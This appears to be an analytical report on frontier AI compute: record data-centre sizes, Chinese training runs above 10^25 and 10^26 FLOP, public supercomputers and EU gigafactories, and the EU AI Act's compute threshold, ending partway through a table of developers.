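Since August 2024, the computing power of the largest single data centre has doubled about every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI fitted that trend to only ten observations, and when it varied the data to allow for errors, most results fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold. The record has changed hands repeatedly:

| Date | Largest site | H100e | Developers using it then |
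|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google Papillion | 80,000 | Google DeepMind |
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 | xAI |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 300,000 | Anthropic |
| October 2025 | Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 | OpenAI, Microsoft |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 | Anthropic |
| February 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 490,000 | Meta |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 | Anthropic |
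| May 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 760,000 | Meta |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1.1 million | xAI, Anthropic, Cursor |

Colossus 2 still held the record in November. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists New Carlisle at 1,037 megawatts and Colossus 2 at 946, but New Carlisle's Amazon chips do less computation per watt. Epoch AI doesn't expect a much larger site until the second half of 2027.

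In under two years, seven developers have had use of a record site. They are the five with the most compute overall, plus Microsoft and Cursor. The turnover is less healthy than it looks, because the record kept going to companies that already had a lot of compute. xAI is the only newcomer that joined the list by building its own compute.

The second-largest site also matters, but a better test is how many developers have a site big enough to complete a training run of Grok 4's size in 90 days. Such a run takes 163,000 H100e. In Epoch AI's June 2026 data, 17 sites had at least 170,000 H100e. Sixteen of them have named users, and those users are the same seven companies. The data covered only about a quarter of the world's AI compute, but Epoch AI looked for the largest sites first, so it has probably missed few of this size in the United States.

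### Is one site still necessary?

Google owns more AI compute than anyone, but it hasn't held the record since 2024. Its largest site in the June data had about 310,000 H100e, less than half as many as Meta's. This is partly because Epoch AI counts buildings as one data centre only if they are within about 10 kilometres of each other. Google's three sites around Columbus, Ohio, together had about 520,000 H100e. OODA Loop's *xAI's Colossus 2* calls Google the "master of multi-datacenter-training" and leaves it out when ranking single clusters.

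In the usual method, each site processes a different part of the same batch of data, and the sites exchange their proposed adjustments to the model before starting the next batch. Every site waits for the slowest, so long distances, narrow connections and older chips reduce utilization. Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites, because they can generate the model's practice attempts separately and send back only the results.

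xAI's experience suggests that this is hard to do well. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX ran into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres. Colossus 1 has a mixture of H100s, H200s and newer chips, while Colossus 2 has only newer ones. If a company with this much hardware struggled to join sites in the same metropolitan area, most newcomers would probably find it harder still.

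Few developers currently need more than one site for a training run. Grok 4 would have occupied about 80% of the largest site in early 2025, if xAI trained it in 90 days with 16-bit numbers. On the same assumptions, the 2026 model that the forum analyst estimated at 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP would have taken about 420,000 H100e, or 90% of the largest site at the end of 2025. With 8-bit numbers, as the analyst assumed, it would have taken about 200,000 H100e. Either way, it would have fit on one site, and Colossus 2 now has more than twice the compute that the 16-bit run would have needed. A run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy about 3% of Colossus 2.

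That could change if the largest runs start growing fivefold a year again. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projected that by June 2030 the leading machine would need 9 gigawatts of power and $200 billion of hardware. Few locations could supply that much power, so developers would have to split the work between sites. Companies with several large data centres and fast connections between them would then have an advantage that a single site like Colossus couldn't match, however quickly it was built.

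## Chinese developers: how many can train at 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP

By mid-2025, three Chinese developers had trained models above 10^25 FLOP, and by late 2026 there were five or six. Nobody has identified a Chinese run above 10^26 FLOP. China has enough chips for dozens of such runs, but at the end of 2025 it had only slightly more AI compute than OpenAI alone used. At least ten developers compete for that compute.

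### The count at each threshold

Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of 33 models above 10^25 FLOP includes four from China: ByteDance's Doubao-pro, Huawei's Pangu Ultra, and two GLM-4 models from Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Epoch AI found them by searching Chinese leaderboards for models that outscored others known to be just below the threshold. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) estimates the compute for two newer models, LongCat 2.0 from the food delivery company Meituan and Kimi K3 from the start-up Moonshot AI.

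| Developer | Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | GLM-4-Plus | 3.6 × 10^25 | low-precision estimate |
| ByteDance | Doubao-pro | 2.5 × 10^25 | parameters and tokens |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | 2.2–2.4 × 10^25 | parameters, with an assumed token count |
| Huawei | Pangu Ultra | 1.1 × 10^25 | parameters and tokens |
| Meituan | LongCat 2.0 | 1.0 × 10^25 | parameters and tokens |
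| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10^24 | parameters and tokens, pretraining only |
| Alibaba | Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | an older model |

Four of the seven estimates are within 25% of 10^25 FLOP, so the count depends heavily on the exact threshold. The count would be seven at 5 × 10^24 FLOP and three at 1.5 × 10^25.

The largest figure, for GLM-4-Plus, is also the most doubtful. Training with that much compute would have cost nearly $100 million at the prices Epoch AI assumed for Z.ai, over three times what Epoch estimates Z.ai spent on all its final training runs in the year to June 2025. Z.ai probably still belongs on the list, because its other GLM-4 model took about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

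Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each token, but Moonshot hasn't disclosed how many tokens it trained on. Cunningham assumes 35 trillion, the figure for LongCat. That seems reasonable, since Moonshot trained *Kimi K2* (2025) on 15.5 trillion tokens and added about 15 trillion more for *Kimi K2.5* (2026). K3 would fall below 10^25 FLOP only if Moonshot had used fewer than 16 trillion tokens. To exceed 10^26 FLOP, Moonshot would have needed 160 trillion tokens, more than four times as many as DeepSeek or Meituan used.

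Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B would have crossed 10^25 FLOP with 27% more compute, and the company has very likely trained a larger model since. But there don't seem to be public estimates of training compute for the 2026 models of Alibaba, ByteDance or Z.ai. If there has been an unnoticed Chinese training run above 10^26 FLOP, it was probably for a closed model, since developers of open-weight models usually publish enough to allow an estimate. ByteDance is the most obvious candidate for such a run.

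No known Chinese run reaches the moving frontier threshold of 5 × 10^25 FLOP either. Kimi K3 used about a twentieth of Grok 4's training compute.

### DeepSeek-V3 and V4

DeepSeek documented its V3 run unusually well. It trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens using 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower connections between chips. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the chip time for each stage:

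| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.33 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.24 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.58 million |

Pretraining took about 54 days. The cost is the rent for those hours and leaves out the experiments that came before.

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, according to the language model survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025). Its pretraining compute was therefore 6 × 37 billion active parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses its own formulas to estimate 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and 2.5 million GPU hours, which is close enough to DeepSeek's reported hours to make them quite credible.

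Each chip averaged about 35% of its 16-bit peak, which is ordinary, even though V3 trained partly in the faster 8-bit format. DeepSeek saved money mainly by needing fewer operations. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million H100 hours, 11 times as many chip hours as V3. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) describes the Llama model's performance as comparable to V3's or worse.

V3's training compute was well below both thresholds. At the same speed, DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s would have needed 165 days to reach 10^25 FLOP and four and a half years to reach 10^26. Finishing a 10^26 FLOP run in 90 days would have taken about 38,000 H800s.

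DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the larger version, V4-Pro, uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token and trained on 33 trillion tokens. That gives 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, three times V3's compute. The smaller V4-Flash took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek describes the training setup in detail but doesn't give the number of chips or hours used. At V3's speed per chip, V4-Pro would have taken 7.9 million H800 hours, or about 3,600 chips for 90 days.

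An extra 3% would put V4-Pro above 10^25 FLOP, and its post-training probably added that much. DeepSeek trained separate specialists in areas like mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to reproduce their skills. The six-operations rule also omits the calculations that relate each token to earlier ones. DeepSeek is therefore probably the sixth developer if post-training is included.

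It isn't clear which chips DeepSeek used to train V4. Huawei said its chips would support the model, and Reuters reported that DeepSeek had used them for some of the training, but neither account establishes that it used them for pretraining. In a leaked talk with investors, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said the company had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips. Cunningham concludes that these could have served DeepSeek's users and handled much of its post-training.

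### How much compute China has

The United States bars sales of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022, including domestic chips, has ended up in China, compared with 72% in the United States. That would be about 2 million H100e at the end of 2025. Smuggled chips made up perhaps a third of this, or 660,000 H100e, though the plausible range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

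Domestic production can't fill the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The main constraint is high-bandwidth memory, of which Nvidia has 73 times as much usable supply. By 2028, Chinese factories may reduce that ratio to 11, but Epoch AI expects Nvidia to get nine times as much computation from each gigabyte. Together, these ratios mean that Huawei's output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's without foreign memory.

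US chip exports could increase China's computing power faster than Huawei can. The Trump administration has cleared exports of the H200, which has the same peak speed as the H100 but more memory. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. They would also more than double the computing power China had at the end of 2025.

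China's two million H100e could support about 60 runs of 10^26 FLOP at once. But a developer that does research and serves users as OpenAI does needs about 170,000 H100e to train one such model a year, and China had enough for only 12 such developers. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) found models from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai among the ten most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Adding ByteDance, Alibaba, Huawei and Meituan makes ten developers. If they had divided all of China's chips equally, each would have had 200,000 H100e, about as much as xAI had at the end of 2024. That would have left no chips for other companies or for recommending content on ByteDance's apps.

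The chips also come in many incompatible types. Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer, shipped an estimated 142,000 accelerators in 2025, and several smaller firms make their own. Cunningham explains that developers can't simply combine these chips into one training cluster because their software and number formats differ, though developers can use each type separately to run experiments and serve users. Epoch AI describes even the software for Huawei's chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, and expects developers to prefer Western chips for training when they can get them. Based on a study of 1,604 job postings, Epoch AI (2026) guesses that Chinese laboratories often use domestic chips to serve models but rarely to pretrain large ones.

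### What a site like Horinger could train

One of China's largest AI data centres, in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had about 81,000 H100e of Huawei chips in August 2026, roughly 7% as much compute as Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates its capital cost at $6.4 billion, or $79,000 per H100e, about two and a half times the figure for Colossus 2.

At 40% utilization with 16-bit numbers, the site could perform 3.2 × 10^19 operations per second (81,000 × 989 trillion × 0.4). The older Huawei chips there probably can't match this in practice. Huawei reported 30% utilization when it trained Pangu Ultra on about 6,000 chips, and Cunningham assumes that failures and delays would waste another 25% to 60% of the time on a large cluster.

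| Site and assumptions | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Horinger, 40% utilization | 36 days | 12 months |
| Horinger, 30% utilization | 48 days | 16 months |
| Horinger, 30%, with 25% of the time lost | 64 days | 21 months |
| Horinger, 30%, with 60% of the time lost | 120 days | 3.3 years |
| Colossus 2, 40% utilization | 3 days | 27 days |

A developer with the whole site could train a 10^26 FLOP model within the usual two to four months, but a 10^27 FLOP run would exceed the practical limit of about nine months, even under the best assumptions. The capacity is new, since the site had only 19,000 H100e until spring 2026. Huawei owns the chips and could use them for a 10^26 FLOP run itself, but another developer would have to persuade Huawei to turn other customers away.

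Meituan's LongCat run shows that Chinese companies can manage a large cluster of domestic chips. Meituan says it used more than 50,000 of them and never had to return to an earlier saved version of the model. Cunningham finds the account technically plausible and estimates that the run took about 33 days, though Meituan hasn't disclosed the run's duration or utilization. The run used only a tenth of 10^26 FLOP.

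The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* describes plans for a one-gigawatt site. Epoch AI expects Horinger's next building, with newer Huawei chips, to provide about 270 H100e per megawatt. At that rate, one gigawatt would give DeepSeek around 270,000 H100e, a quarter of what Colossus 2 already has but more than enough for a 10^26 FLOP run.

### Renting chips abroad

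A Chinese developer can get around the domestic shortage by renting Nvidia chips abroad. This is usually legal because US export rules mainly cover the movement of physical goods. Wallstreetcn's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, a report on the growing risks of using computing power in Southeast Asia, lists exceptions, such as renting through a shell company to hide the real customer. Data-centre staff it quotes say many Chinese companies now train models abroad and serve them in China.

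Access to rented chips could determine whether a developer reaches 10^26 FLOP. Cunningham estimates that a training run the size of Kimi K3 would take about 27,000 of Huawei's newest training chips, or about 2,800 Nvidia GB300s, for 90 days. Scaling those figures to 10^26 FLOP gives around 110,000 Huawei chips or 12,000 GB300s. A start-up that owns no hardware might be able to rent the Nvidia cluster.

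There is fairly good evidence that this is happening on a large scale, although nobody has published a total. Contracted data-centre capacity in the Malaysian state of Johor rose from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to over 2.3 gigawatts. A tenth of that, filled with Nvidia's GB200s, would hold about 280,000 H100e, more than three times Horinger's capacity. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* says that Moonshot mainly wanted capacity to serve users in Europe but also asked about training clusters.

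In July 2026, the White House's science adviser accused Moonshot of training on a GB300 cluster in Thailand. The accusation comes from a government in a trade dispute, but *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department took the general issue seriously enough to begin listing the countries where Chinese companies rent chips.

This access may not last. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to let the Commerce Department regulate remote access, and the bill was still pending in the Senate in November. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reports that companies were hurrying to reserve foreign capacity in case the rules tightened. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that Nvidia was already requiring its partners to keep 51%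 of their business non-Chinese. ByteDance and others have found that they can train models by linking large numbers of Nvidia's desktop chips, according to Liu's *Nvidia's Desktop Chips Become China's Fallback for AI Training*.

### Too few chips, or no need for more?

No known Chinese training run exceeds 10^26 FLOP. Chinese developers may each have too few chips, or they may prefer smaller runs because efficient methods serve them better.

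Liang has said that money was never DeepSeek's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Moonshot's situation supports him. The company raised $3.5 billion in its latest funding round, about 25 times the cost of renting compute for a 10^26 FLOP run, but had to pause new subscriptions after K3's release because it was short of compute.

Moonshot also wants larger runs. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, the company believes open models have neglected pretraining scale and will fall further behind closed models unless they catch up in scale. Moonshot's training compute rose seven- or eightfold from K2 to K3, in about a year.

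The main evidence that Chinese developers keep their training runs small by choice is how well those runs have performed. DeepSeek-V3 matched Llama 3.1 405B with less than a tenth of the compute, and K3 scored nearly as well as the latest American models on many tests. DeepSeek also put much of its effort on V4 into making the model cheap to use. With a million tokens of input, V4-Pro needs only 27% as many operations per token as its predecessor. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) suggests that Chinese developers may be competing on price instead of trying to build the most capable model.

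Price can't be the whole explanation, though. Moonshot charges $3 and $15 per million tokens for K3, and *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that this wasn't a discount. American developers can also copy most of the efficient methods Chinese developers publish. Epoch AI thinks distillation can cut the compute needed severalfold, but probably not enough to overcome a tenfold disadvantage. Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, and Z.ai's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said the gap may be widening.

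For start-ups such as Moonshot and DeepSeek, hardware therefore looks like the main limit, and they cope with it largely through efficiency. By contrast, in mid-2025 Epoch AI named ByteDance as the only Chinese company among seven known to have enough hardware for large-scale training. A 10^26 FLOP run would occupy less than 2% of the chips China had at the end of 2025, so if ByteDance hasn't done one, it has probably chosen to use its chips for something else. Huawei could do such a run at Horinger, and Alibaba and Tencent could too if each controls at least 2% of the country's chips.

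## Governments and publicly funded computing

The US government owns a supercomputer, El Capitan, that could on paper complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about two months. JUPITER, a public machine in Germany, would need about four. No government is known to have done such a run, and both machines are also needed for other work. Most public AI programmes don't own chips on this scale. They buy time on companies' hardware or host data centres that mainly serve foreign companies.

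### Public and private supercomputers

Governments once owned the largest machines. In January 2019, the leading AI supercomputer was Summit, at the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Its 27,648 Nvidia chips were equivalent to about 3,500 H100s. Even at 20% utilization, Summit could have matched GPT-3's training compute in about five days. The US government therefore had enough hardware to train GPT-3 more than a year before OpenAI published the model.

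Companies have since overtaken governments by a wide margin. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* tracked 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025, and Epoch AI, whose researchers worked on the study, later published growth rates for the total capacity in each sector:

| | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|
| Share of performance, 2019 | about 60% | under 40% |
| Share of performance, 2025 | about 15% | about 80% |
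| Growth of total capacity, per year | 1.8× | 2.7× |
| Growth of the leading systems, per year | 1.9× | 2.7× |

"Public" here means that a government or university owns the system. The remaining few percent have mixed ownership, which includes company projects that got more than a quarter of their funding from a government. By a rough calculation from the study's totals, in March 2025 all the public systems it covers had slightly less computing power combined than xAI's Colossus alone.

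The study covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and its coverage is uneven, with about half of Meta's systems and none of Apple's. Governments usually publish more about their machines than companies do, so the true public share is probably below 15%. If the study found every public system, public systems made up only about 2% of the world's capacity.

This reasoning doesn't apply to secret machines. An intelligence agency wouldn't announce its cluster, and a cluster of 33,000 H100e, enough for a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP, could easily go unnoticed in the sales data because it would be only about half a percent of the AI chips sold by the end of 2024.

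### What El Capitan and JUPITER could train

El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, was the largest known public AI supercomputer in March 2025. It had 22% of the performance of Colossus, the largest private one, which works out to about 44,000 H100 equivalents for El Capitan. *Tender Specifications* (2026), from the EU's joint supercomputing body, EuroHPC JU, puts JUPITER at about 24,000 H100 equivalents.

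| Machine | H100e | Time for 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilization | At 20% utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | 44,000 | 66 days | 133 days |
| JUPITER | 24,000 | 122 days | 244 days |

The last column may be more realistic for a team without experience of large runs. Even then, both machines would finish within the practical limit of nine months.

But each run would take the whole machine. El Capitan's main job is simulating nuclear weapons, and JUPITER serves researchers and companies across Europe. A government could set that work aside in an emergency, but it would still have little compute for experiments. A laboratory that does research at OpenAI's rate needs about 85,000 H100e all year to train one 10^26 FLOP model, more than the two machines have together. A government with one of these machines could perhaps reproduce a model whose recipe was already known, but it would struggle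 to keep up with the leading companies after that.

The gap is also widening. If the leading public and private systems kept growing at the rates in the study, the largest public machine would have about 8% of the largest private one's performance by early 2028, down from 22%. Colossus 2 already has 25 times El Capitan's capacity.

### The EU's gigafactories

The largest public programme in Europe is a plan for up to seven "AI gigafactories", four medium-sized and three large. Each would open with a first phase and expand later. EuroHPC JU sets these minimum sizes, from which the training compute follows at 40% utilization:

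| Site | Minimum H100e | FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Medium, first phase | 25,000 | 0.8 × 10^26 |
| Large, first phase | 40,000 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| Medium, full size | 75,000 | 2.3 × 10^26 |
| Large, full size | 100,000 | 3.1 × 10^26 |

A large site could pass 10^26 FLOP in 73 days when it first opens and in 29 days at full size. If a full-size site existed now, it could train a model with about 60% of Grok 4's training compute, well within a factor of ten of the largest known run.

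EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) schedules the selection of winners for early 2027 and allows them a further 18 months to start operations. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026) gives mid-2028 as the target for opening the gigafactories. The expansion has to wait for money from the next EU budget and can then take another year, so a site with 100,000 H100e is unlikely before 2029.

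By mid-2029, the largest training run will probably be far beyond what a full-size large site could do in 90 days. If the largest run grows 2.5-fold a year from Grok 4, in line with the supply of chips, it will use about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, over 60 times what such a site could do in that time. At 4.2-fold a year, the rate that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* cites for 2018 to 2024, it would be about 500 times. Even in the slower case, a site would need about 630,000 H100e to come within a factor of ten, slightly more than the 600,000 minimum for all seven gigafactories combined.

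These sizes are minimums, and the tender sets no upper limit. A consortium with a large enough customer could build something much bigger, but the EU wouldn't pay more towards it.

### Who would control a gigafactory

Companies will lead the consortia that build and run the EU's AI gigafactories, and each site is estimated to cost at least €4–5 billion. The EU and its member states will buy computing time over several years. The EU's payments can't exceed 17% of what a site spends on computing infrastructure, or €1 billion for a large site, and member states must at least match them. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that the EU has committed only €1 billion for all seven sites so far. Another €4 billion depends on the next budget.

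Public buyers might therefore cover about a third of a site's hardware cost, but they would probably get less than a third of its computing time, because the price also covers electricity, staff and services. At the large sites, 40% of the initial purchase is for ready-made AI services rather than tools for building models.

That could still be enough for one large run, since a 10^26 FLOP run on a full-size large site would take about 8% of a year's computing time if the operator provided the whole machine at once. The tender calls for operators to make such blocks available for very large training jobs, but only on a "best-efforts basis" and by mutual agreement, so a government that wanted to train a model quickly might have to wait for other customers.

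Those other customers may be American. The rules let global cloud companies take large blocks of capacity, and they exempt the services run on it from many of the sovereignty conditions. Open Future points out that the companies with enough demand to make a gigafactory profitable are likely to be the ones Europe wants to depend on less. However, a public oversight body must approve any access deal with a foreign customer that raises security concerns.

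Another objection is that Europe has too few developers who need such large clusters. Sieker (2025), in *Built for Purpose*, counts only one leading European laboratory, Mistral, and recommends that gigafactories serve many smaller customers. That would be a sensible way to keep the machines busy, but it would make them less useful for frontier training, because an operator with hundreds of tenants can't easily free the whole site for a single run.

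The programme was still collecting bids in late 2026. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported on 22 October that the Commission had moved the deadline from 12 November to 3 December after receiving no offers. The lack of offers was probably less serious than it looks, because bidders for large contracts often wait until the last few days. Two weeks later, the deadline for the medium sites alone was extended again, to 4 February 2027, because member states needed more time to commit money from their national budgets, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Bidding for the large sites closed on 3 December, and no count of the bids seems to be public yet.

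Eighteen member states have signed the purchasing agreement, according to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. Agence Europe lists only Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain as competing for large sites.

At least one group has announced a bid. *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) describes a consortium that includes Nokia and Telia and plans linked sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden. None of those countries is on Agence Europe's list, so the bid is presumably for a medium site. The tender's rules would eventually require at least one location to have 75,000 H100e by itself, which matters more for a single training run than the combined total across sites.

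### National model projects

Many governments are paying for models well below the frontier. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, tracks 185 government-backed AI projects. As of June 2026, 21 of them were training sub-frontier models from scratch, more than double the number at the end of 2024. Most countries with model projects adapt an existing open-weight model instead, which costs far less.

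South Korea's A.X K1 is one of the better-documented government-funded models. A consortium led by SK Telecom built it with government grants. The model uses 33 billion parameters for each token and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about 2 × 10^24 FLOP (6 × 33 billion × 10 trillion). That is about a fifth of the 10^25 FLOP threshold in EU law and a fiftieth of 10^26 FLOP.

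SK Telecom trained its national model on 1,024 to 1,536 H200s over about 73 days, which implies that the chips ran at 21% to 31% of their peak 16-bit speed. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in the same time at the same speed per chip would take roughly 50,000 to 80,000 H200s. The company obtained the chips itself, so the South Korean government helped pay for the model without owning the hardware.

The growing number of projects is good evidence that governments want their own models. It is a poor measure of whether they could train a frontier model, because large and small projects count equally and one country can have several.

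Most of these programmes depend on American suppliers. More than three fifths of the national infrastructure and model projects have a disclosed foreign partner, and four fifths of those involve a US company. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects. A government that owns its data centre may therefore still need American approval to expand it.

### Announced and operating chips in the Gulf and South Korea

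The Middle East and East Asia account for more than 80% of the government-backed AI investment that CNAS could trace, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan for nearly two thirds. But these totals combine early plans with money already spent. The next table separates working chips from the plans in Epoch AI's database, which date from 2025:

| Project | Status | H100e | Owner or operator |
|---|---|---|---|
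| Abu Dhabi government cloud | operating | about 10,000 | Oracle runs it |
| A.X K1 cluster, South Korea | operating | up to 1,536 | SK Telecom |
| Humain, Saudi Arabia, first phase | announced | about 45,000 | Humain, a state-backed company |
| Humain, 500 megawatts | planned for 2030 | 1.5 million | Humain |
| Stargate UAE, 1 gigawatt | planned for 2029 | 2.5 million | OpenAI's Stargate venture |
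| UAE–US campus, 5 gigawatts | planned for 2030 | 20 million | G42, an Emirati company, with US companies |
| South Korea, 3 gigawatts | planned for 2028 | 5.1 million | private |

The figures for the campus include Stargate UAE. The largest plan is about 2,000 times the size of the Abu Dhabi cloud. Some first phases may have opened since the announcements, so the table could understate what is running now.

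The planned figures are very rough because Epoch AI derived them from each site's stated power and expected completion date, which required guessing how much compute future chips will provide per megawatt. For the 5-gigawatt campus, it assumes about 4,000 H100e per megawatt, over three times what Nvidia's GB200 provides. With GB200s, the same power would support about 6 million H100e.

Abu Dhabi's working cloud has more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips and a budget of $3.54 billion. If those chips amount to about 10,000 H100 equivalents, a 10^26 FLOP training run would take them about nine and a half months, slightly longer than is worthwhile. The first phase planned by Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, calls for 18,000 Nvidia GB300s, which could do about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. If Humain has installed them, it has enough hardware for such a run.

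### Owning, commanding and hosting chips

A state that owns its chips can start a training run without anyone's permission, so it counts as both an owner and a user. At 10^26 FLOP, the United States qualifies through El Capitan. JUPITER is a joint European machine and should count once, not once for each country that helped pay for it. China's government may also qualify, because it would need only 33,000 H100e, less than 2% of the country's chips, but Chinese owners seem to have become more secretive about their machines. Neither El Capitan nor JUPITER is large enough to meet the stricter standard of 85,000 H100e for a full year.

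Many more states could rent chips from private companies, which would give them compute without adding to the world's supply of chips. Renting enough compute for one 10^26 FLOP run costs about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour. CNAS finds that disclosed investment outside the ten biggest spenders rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars, so quite a few governments could afford one run if a company were willing to rent to them. Far fewer could pay the $1.5 billion a year that research at OpenAI's rate would cost.

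The United States and China own relatively little compute themselves, but they would control far more if they could order companies to hand over the data centres on their territory. The United States would then control about three quarters of the computing performance recorded in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, and China about 15%, putting both far ahead of every other state. How much a government could legally take, and how quickly, depends on its emergency powers. It would also need the companies' engineers, since few governments employ people who have trained a frontier model.

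Hosting a data center gives a state the weakest claim to holding compute. The Emirati government could inspect Stargate UAE, tax it or cut off its power, but OpenAI would decide what runs there. If the government seized the site, it would probably get the software but not the people who know how to use it, and the supply of spare parts would soon stop. Malaysia is an even clearer case, because Chinese developers rent American-designed chips there that the Malaysian government neither owns nor uses. Counting hosts would add several countries that can't train a large model themselves.

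Hosts matter more for an agreement to limit large training runs. Inspectors would need their permission to enter the sites, and a host that refused to join could rent its data centres to developers trying to avoid the limit.

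## The EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold: which developers have crossed it

By mid-2025, 12 developers had trained a model with about 10^25 FLOP or more, the threshold above which EU law presumes a model poses "systemic risk". At least 14 had done so by late 2026. Only five of the original 12 had used at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run, and at least one of the other seven has stopped training models of this size.

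### The rule

The EU's AI Act regulates "general-purpose" models, which can do many different tasks, and sets stricter duties for those as capable as the most advanced. Nobody can measure a model's capabilities before it exists, so the Act uses training compute as a stand-in. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP belongs in the stricter category.

The duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the model and puts it on the EU market under its own name, whether or not it owns the chips. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold or of learning that it will. Developers have to reserve chips in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before a large pretraining run begins. A notification can arrive months before the model is finished. The provider must also test the model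 for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Open-weight models are not exempt from any of these duties.

A provider can contest the presumption with evidence that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, though pointing to safeguards generally won't help. The Commission can also put a model below the threshold in the stricter category if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It could do this with a model like DeepSeek-V3, which was trained with about a third of the threshold compute.

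A company can also come under the rule by modifying someone else's model. It generally becomes the provider of the new version if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original is a systemic-risk model and the company can't find out how much compute it took to train, the cut-off is a third of the threshold, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek used about that much to pretrain V3. The Commission says few modifications are currently large enough to meet these criteria.

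EU negotiators agreed on the systemic-risk category on 8 December 2023, according to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*. By Epoch AI's later estimates, at most four models had then reached 10^25 FLOP: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, Inflection-2 from the start-up Inflection, and Google's Gemini Ultra, which Google had announced two days earlier but not yet released. Gemini Ultra, the largest, took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, five times the threshold. At the time, the threshold was a reasonable way to identify "the most advanced models". By July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4, the largest training run had used about 50 times the threshold.

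### Twelve developers or five

Epoch AI's list of models above the threshold, which uses data up to mid-2025, has 33 entries. Sorting them by developer gives twelve organisations:

| Developer | Models on the list | Largest estimate (FLOP) | Model | Within a factor of ten of Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 2 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Grok 3 | yes |
| Anthropic | 5 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Claude Opus 4 | yes |
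| OpenAI | 8 | 6.4 × 10^25 | GPT-4.5 | yes |
| Meta | 2 | 5.2 × 10^25 | Llama 4 Behemoth | yes |
| Google | 6 | 5.0 × 10^25 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | yes |
| Zhipu (now Z.ai) | 2 | 3.6 × 10^25 | GLM-4-Plus | no |
| ByteDance | 1 | 2.5 × 10^25 | Doubao-pro | no |
| Mistral | 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Mistral Large 2 | no |
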